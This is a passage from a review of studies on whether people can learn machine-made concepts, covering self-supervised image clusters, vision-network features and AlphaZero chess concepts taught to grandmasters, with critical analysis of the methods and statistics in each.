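The rule for winning in two moves was to make a move that leaves you with two pairs and your opponent with none. A pair is two of the three territories needed to win, with the third still free. People who saw this rule explained did better after training than those who did not (p = 0.028). The rule for winning in three moves has seven clauses, and people's performance fell after they saw it explained (p = 0.005). The explanation for winning in one move made no clear difference.

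Ai and colleagues argue that an explanation does harm if learning it means searching through too many possible rules. In their calculation, the number of possible rules with n clauses is

4ⁿ × 2³ⁿ = 32ⁿ,

which gives about 1,000 rules with two clauses, a million with four and 34 billion with seven. They inferred people's limit from the strategies that participants wrote down. The online group rarely described more than two clauses of the longest rule, and a small group of students rarely more than four.

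This is only weak evidence for a general limit on rule length. The limit came from the same experiment it was meant to explain, and only one rule exceeded it. That rule also required people to think further ahead, which could explain the harm. In three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses, explanations had no consistent effect.

### The missing test

No published study appears to have tested whether these scores predict how well people learn a network's units. La Rosa and Gilpin asked 100 people to rate how well formulas matched the places where units responded, but did not ask them to learn a unit and sort new pictures.

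Boggust and colleagues showed 24 AI experts structured or ordinary-English descriptions of features from GPT-2. They asked them to write three phrases that would activate each feature and one similar phrase that would not. For 9 of the 12 features, people who saw the structured description separated the two kinds of phrase at least as well as people who saw the ordinary one. For a feature that responds to times followed by "p.m.", everyone with the structured description included "p.m.", but one person with the ordinary description wrote about the evening without it. The experiment didn't test whether features with more components were harder to understand.

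An experimenter could test this directly by teaching people pairs of units, such as the water unit and the mixed unit, whose formulas have the same length and fit about equally well. If people learned both units equally well, formula length might be a useful score despite its faults. If they learned the water unit much better, resemblance among the pictures would be the better guide. The experimenter should mark answers by the unit's actual response to new pictures, because marking them by the formula would test only whether people had learned the formula.

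## What happened when people were taught machine-made concepts

Researchers have also taught people other kinds of machine-made concepts. In one study, people learned groups of photographs that networks had formed without labels. In another, four chess grandmasters studied positions that illustrate concepts inside the program AlphaZero. Neither study was designed to test theories of category learning, so their results are relevant to only some of the predictions.

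### Ten pictures from a cluster

Laina, Fong and Vedaldi (2020), in *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning*, examined two methods that train a network on photographs without using labels. SeLa sorts the photographs into 3,000 clusters as it learns. MoCo only turns each photograph into a list of numbers, so the researchers grouped similar lists together to make 3,000 clusters. The photographs came from ImageNet, a collection that people had sorted into 1,000 labelled categories.

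Each question showed ten pictures from a cluster and two new pictures, one from the same cluster and one from outside it. People recruited online chose the new picture that fitted the ten better. Laina and colleagues define the learnability of a cluster C, which they also call its semantic coherence, as the average accuracy on such questions:

learnability(C) = P(person picks the member, given ten examples of C)

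To measure describability, they kept the two new pictures but replaced the ten examples with a short description D:

describability(C, D) = P(person picks the member, given D)

Guessing gives 50% on either measure. A low describability score can mean that the cluster is hard to describe or that someone described it badly.

The researchers also measured how closely each cluster matched ImageNet's labels. If pᵢ is the share of a cluster's pictures that have label i, then

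purity = 1 − H / log 1000, where H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

Purity is 1 if all the pictures in a cluster have the same label. A cluster with a purity of 0.35 is as mixed as one whose pictures are spread evenly over about 90 labels. For each method, the researchers tested ten clusters from each band of purity, with 20 questions per cluster and three people answering each question. The table shows four of the seven bands.

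| Method | Purity | Ten examples, random outsider | Ten examples, outsider from the most similar cluster | Description by a person | Automatic description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeLa | 0.3–0.4 | 71.8% | 55.3% | 84.2% | 78.7% |
| SeLa | 0.4–0.5 | 94.2% | 60.0% | 95.3% | 93.3% |
| SeLa | 0.6–0.7 | 99.7% | 63.2% | 97.0% | 96.0% |
| SeLa | 0.9–1.0 | 98.8% | 72.2% | 98.8% | 97.3% |
| MoCo | 0.3–0.4 | 89.8% | 56.8% | 78.3% | 83.7% |
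| MoCo | 0.4–0.5 | 93.8% | 63.2% | 95.0% | 90.7% |
| MoCo | 0.6–0.7 | 98.8% | 64.7% | 96.3% | 96.8% |
| MoCo | 0.9–1.0 | 99.2% | 74.8% | 98.5% | 97.3% |

With a random outsider, accuracy averaged about 94% or more in every band except the lowest, compared with 99.0% on 20 of ImageNet's own categories. People therefore did nearly as well on many clusters that match no ImageNet label as on human-made categories.

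However, a cluster that matches ImageNet's labels poorly can still be familiar to people. One cluster of middling purity consisted of pictures of babies, and its most common ImageNet label was "bassinet". Purity measures only how well a cluster matches ImageNet's labels, and people know many concepts that aren't among them. The SeLa and MoCo clusters also agreed more with each other (44.0, where 100 means identical groupings) than with ImageNet's categories (40.7 for SeLa and 37.3 for MoCo).

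### The most similar cluster

When the outsider came from the most similar other cluster, accuracy fell to between 55% and 75%. The three people who answered each question often disagreed. For the lowest-purity SeLa clusters, their agreement was 0.07, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

Laina and colleagues think the methods probably split the pictures too finely, since the methods made three times as many clusters as ImageNet has labels. A cluster and the one most similar to it often show the same thing. For example, two SeLa clusters both contain snow leopards, but one shows portraits and the other shows the whole body. Volleyball is also split between indoor courts and beaches.

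These differences are easy to see once someone points them out. But a person who sees ten pictures of beach volleyball can't tell whether the beach matters, because "volleyball" fits all ten. The participants saw only members of a cluster, whereas learners in the psychological experiments usually found out where a category ended when the computer told them that a similar object did not belong. The low scores therefore don't show whether people could learn the finer distinctions. Some pairs of clusters may have no visible difference to learn. A fairer test would show people ten examples from each of the two clusters.

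### When words work better than examples

In the lowest band of purity, descriptions worked better than examples for SeLa (84% against 72%) and worse for MoCo (78% against 90%).

Many clusters in this band consist of blurry or grainy photographs. Laina and colleagues report that a description such as "low quality photo" can convey a cluster better than a few examples. People shown ten blurry photographs of different subjects probably look for something the subjects have in common. The description draws their attention to a property they can already judge, as the page about the bead did for beginners sorting chicks.

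The MoCo result could mean that those clusters share an appearance that is hard to describe. But better wording might have closed part of the gap between words and examples. Automatic descriptions of the same clusters scored 84%, higher than the ones people wrote, although the margins of error overlap slightly.

To produce the automatic descriptions, a program captioned each picture separately. For each cluster, the researchers then chose the caption most like the others in the cluster and least like those outside it. This works poorly when the pictures share a material or a shape instead of a subject. A cluster of things made of felt was described as "tennis ball", and a cluster of black circles as "cup of coffee", though people might easily recognise both groups.

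People did slightly worse with words than with examples even on human categories. They scored 95.6% on the ImageNet categories when they saw only the category's name. A gap of three or four points between words and examples is therefore not evidence that a cluster is unusually hard to describe.

### What a two-choice question can hide

A person can score high on these questions while knowing little about the cluster. Suppose volleyball pictures fill three clusters of equal size, and a person who studies one of them learns only "volleyball". If about one picture in a thousand shows volleyball, a picture drawn at random from outside the cluster almost never will, so the person will score nearly 100%. But two-thirds of the pictures they would accept as members belong to the other two clusters, and when the outside picture comes from one of those, they can only guess.

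Guessing also makes low scores look better than they are. If a person knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, their accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2. A score of 72% then means they knew 44% of the answers, and a score of 55% means they knew about 10%.

This correction assumes that people who know nothing about the concept score 50%, but they can score higher. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) checked a common test in which people see pictures that activate a network's feature strongly and others that activate it weakly, then choose which of two new pictures activates it strongly. The researchers replaced the strongly activating pictures with ones from the middle of the range, which contain almost no information about the feature. People still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for one network, ResNet-50, and 53.6% for another, ViT-B/32. They could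 often reject the wrong picture by working out what the feature was not about, such as corn.

The size of this advantage depends on the network, so accounting for it can change which network ranks higher. In earlier research, ResNet-50 was rated easier to understand than ViT-B/32, with 83% against 80%. But ViT-B/32 is further above its new baseline, by 27 points compared with 23 for ResNet-50.

Laina's participants saw no weakly activating pictures, so they had less information for this kind of elimination. Nobody has run the same check on Laina's test, so its true baseline is unknown. Researchers could measure it by showing people ten pictures from an unrelated cluster and counting how often they still choose the member.

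Guessing succeeds less often in other study designs. In a user study for *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025), 72 people had to find the one picture among five that did not belong, so a random guess had a one in five chance of being right. Answering "None" counted as wrong. They also had to name sets of pictures in one or two words.

### Pointing to a feature and describing it

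Colin and colleagues replaced the two-choice question with two tasks in which people could not find the answer by ruling out a wrong one. People first studied nine pictures that strongly activated a feature, maps of where it was active in each, and an artificial image designed to activate it. Some then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new picture. A click on a spot with average activation scored 50, and a click on the spot with the strongest activation scored 100. Others described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

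The analysis covered 377 people and about 13,400 responses. The table shows how well people located the features of six networks, how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were, and how confident they felt.

| Network | Trained on | Location score | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Pictures with category labels | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
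| ViT-B | Pictures with category labels | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Pictures alone | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Pictures alone | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Pictures with text | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Pictures with text | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

People understood the features of ViT-B better than those of the four networks trained without category labels. Training a network to predict human categories may bring its features closer to properties people recognise. If so, it is surprising that training CLIP and SigLIP on text written by people didn't do more to make their features understandable.

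People felt most confident that they understood DINOv2's features, but they scored lowest at locating them. By contrast, students sorting objects by hard rules had been less confident than their answers warranted.

Features were easier to understand in networks where each feature was active in a small area (a rank correlation of 0.91 with the location score) and in networks whose representations matched people's judgments about which kinds of thing are broadly similar (0.84). Matching people's judgments about fine visual detail made no clear difference. These correlations are based on only six networks, and Colin and colleagues tried several possible explanations, so some could be due to chance.

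Automatic measures cannot yet replace such tests. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) compared standard measures of how interpretable a vision network's features are with a new measure, in which a language model describes a feature and then predicts where it will be active. The standard measures did not correlate with one another or with the new one.

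### Extracting concepts from AlphaZero

Most of these picture features probably overlap with things people already know. But the chess program AlphaZero may have concepts that are new even to experts, because it learned by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to extract concepts from it and teach them to grandmasters.

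They began with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves, so that whatever explained the difference was something the program had learned late. For each position, they compared the sequence of moves that AlphaZero chose with a worse sequence it had considered. A concept is a direction v in the network's activations that favours the chosen sequence at every step t:

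v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻

Here zₜ⁺ and zₜ⁻ are the activations for the better and worse sequences. The inequality is reversed for plans that work by preventing something. Many directions satisfy these conditions, so the researchers chose the one with the smallest sum of absolute weights, which tends to have mostly zero weights.

Next, the researchers kept only the concepts that could be taught. For each concept, they collected other positions where the same direction favoured AlphaZero's plan. As the student, they used the most recent earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the teacher's move in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained the student on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. This step removed 97.6% of the concepts.

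Finally, they tested each concept for novelty by trying to reconstruct its direction from patterns in the network's activations, first on human games and then on AlphaZero's own. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always reconstructed it better, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. About 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates survived both filters. Some of these may still not be new to people, because the test compares games, and a grandmaster may understand an idea that rarely appears in them.

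### Four grandmasters

The four players were all current or former world champions of some kind. Each worked on three or four concepts, and no two players had the same ones. They first solved four puzzles per concept, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Player | Before | After |
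|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

All four players improved, and overall accuracy rose from 25% to 47%. Players did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But when changes are counted in whole puzzles, eight gains, three ties and two losses that average 0.85 must have a standard error of at least about 0.32. Chance is therefore a more plausible explanation for the gain than the published standard error implies, particularly with so few players.

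The study had no control group, so it can't show that the players learned these particular concepts. The later puzzles may have been easier, although the researchers assigned puzzles to the two tests at random. Players may also have learned to look for more unusual moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it is less likely with such experienced players.

In the experiments with student networks, students that trained on positions from a single concept improved more than students that trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This was true even on random test positions, so part of what they learned was more general than the concept. The same could be true of the grandmasters. Nobody told them which puzzles belonged together, so they had to notice what the puzzles had in common as well as learn it. The grandmaster study had no second group that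 studied random AlphaZero positions, which would have shown how much of the gain was specific to the concepts.

### What the players missed

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn's advance exposed Black's king, so White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and end up better, despite trading nine points of material for six by the usual count. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster solved none of four puzzles for this concept before training and two of four afterwards.

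Schut and colleagues suggest that players missed such plans because they have firm expectations about which ideas matter in a position. AlphaZero gives less weight to material and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. It also looks for the best move against any reply, whereas people learn to exploit opponents who are short of time or energy. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, the 2023 version of the study, adds that players have less time and computing capacity than the program. Players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move but chose another, which the researchers attribute to overthinking.

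This explanation resembles the finding that people learn a category more easily when its structure fits what they already believe. The players knew the individual ideas in AlphaZero's plans, such as sacrificing material or provoking a weakness, but did not expect them in these positions. However, the researchers based the explanation on the players' solutions and comments. They did not test it, for example by comparing concepts that break familiar principles with concepts that don't.

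The study also doesn't measure how easily the concepts can be described. Schut and colleagues wrote descriptions of some concepts but warn that these may oversimplify, and they taught the concepts only through chess positions. They described one concept roughly as "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", which could fit many plans. We don't know whether a player who read that description would find AlphaZero's moves.

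### Comparison with the psychology

The image clusters fit the prediction that people learn a concept more easily when its members look alike and differ from everything else. This is weak support, because nearly every theory of category learning predicts it. The success of "low quality photo" fits a more specific prediction from the instruction experiment with striped disks, which is that a description helps when it names something people can already judge.

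The scores against similar clusters also fit the free-sorting experiments, in which people tended to settle on one obvious property. Here, that property could be "volleyball". But Laina and colleagues did not report what people thought each cluster was, so other explanations are possible.

Neither study can test the predictions about rule length, interacting features or linear separability, because nobody described the clusters or chess concepts in terms of properties that people perceive. The studies also didn't score exceptions separately, so they can't show whether people learned typical members first.

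### Choosing which concepts to teach

How researchers choose which concepts to test affects how learnable machine concepts seem. Laina and colleagues tested the same number of clusters from each band of purity, however many clusters the band contained, so their averages describe the bands and not a network's clusters as a whole. Colin and colleagues tested only features that mattered to the network's predictions, and left out any that were active in more than 10% of image patches. People understood widespread features less well, so leaving them out probably made the networks look somewhat easier to understand.

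Selection was much stricter in the chess study. The 13 concepts came from fewer than 2% of the original candidates, so improvement on eight of them wouldn't show that players could learn the same proportion of what AlphaZero knows. Filtering for teachability should favour concepts that people can learn, but filtering for novelty removes those closest to human play, which might have been easier to learn.

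The other 98% may have been teachable. Schut and colleagues attribute the loss of 97.6% to how they chose the student, so earlier versions of AlphaZero may have already known many of the discarded concepts. An earlier AlphaZero may also be able to learn concepts that people can't, or the reverse. Teaching grandmasters a random sample of the discarded concepts alongside the selected ones would show which way the filters bias the result.

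Work on another chess network suggests that the remaining concepts could be hard for people to learn. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports that human ideas such as control of the centre could be detected with up to 85% accuracy in the network's early layers, but only 50–65% in deeper ones. AlphaZero's concepts also came from late layers. But poor detection of known ideas isn't evidence that people can't learn the concepts that deeper layers use instead.

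Nobody selected the task of telling a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina for being easy to teach. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* reports that networks can do it, while ophthalmologists do no better than chance. But those ophthalmologists had not been taught the network's distinction.
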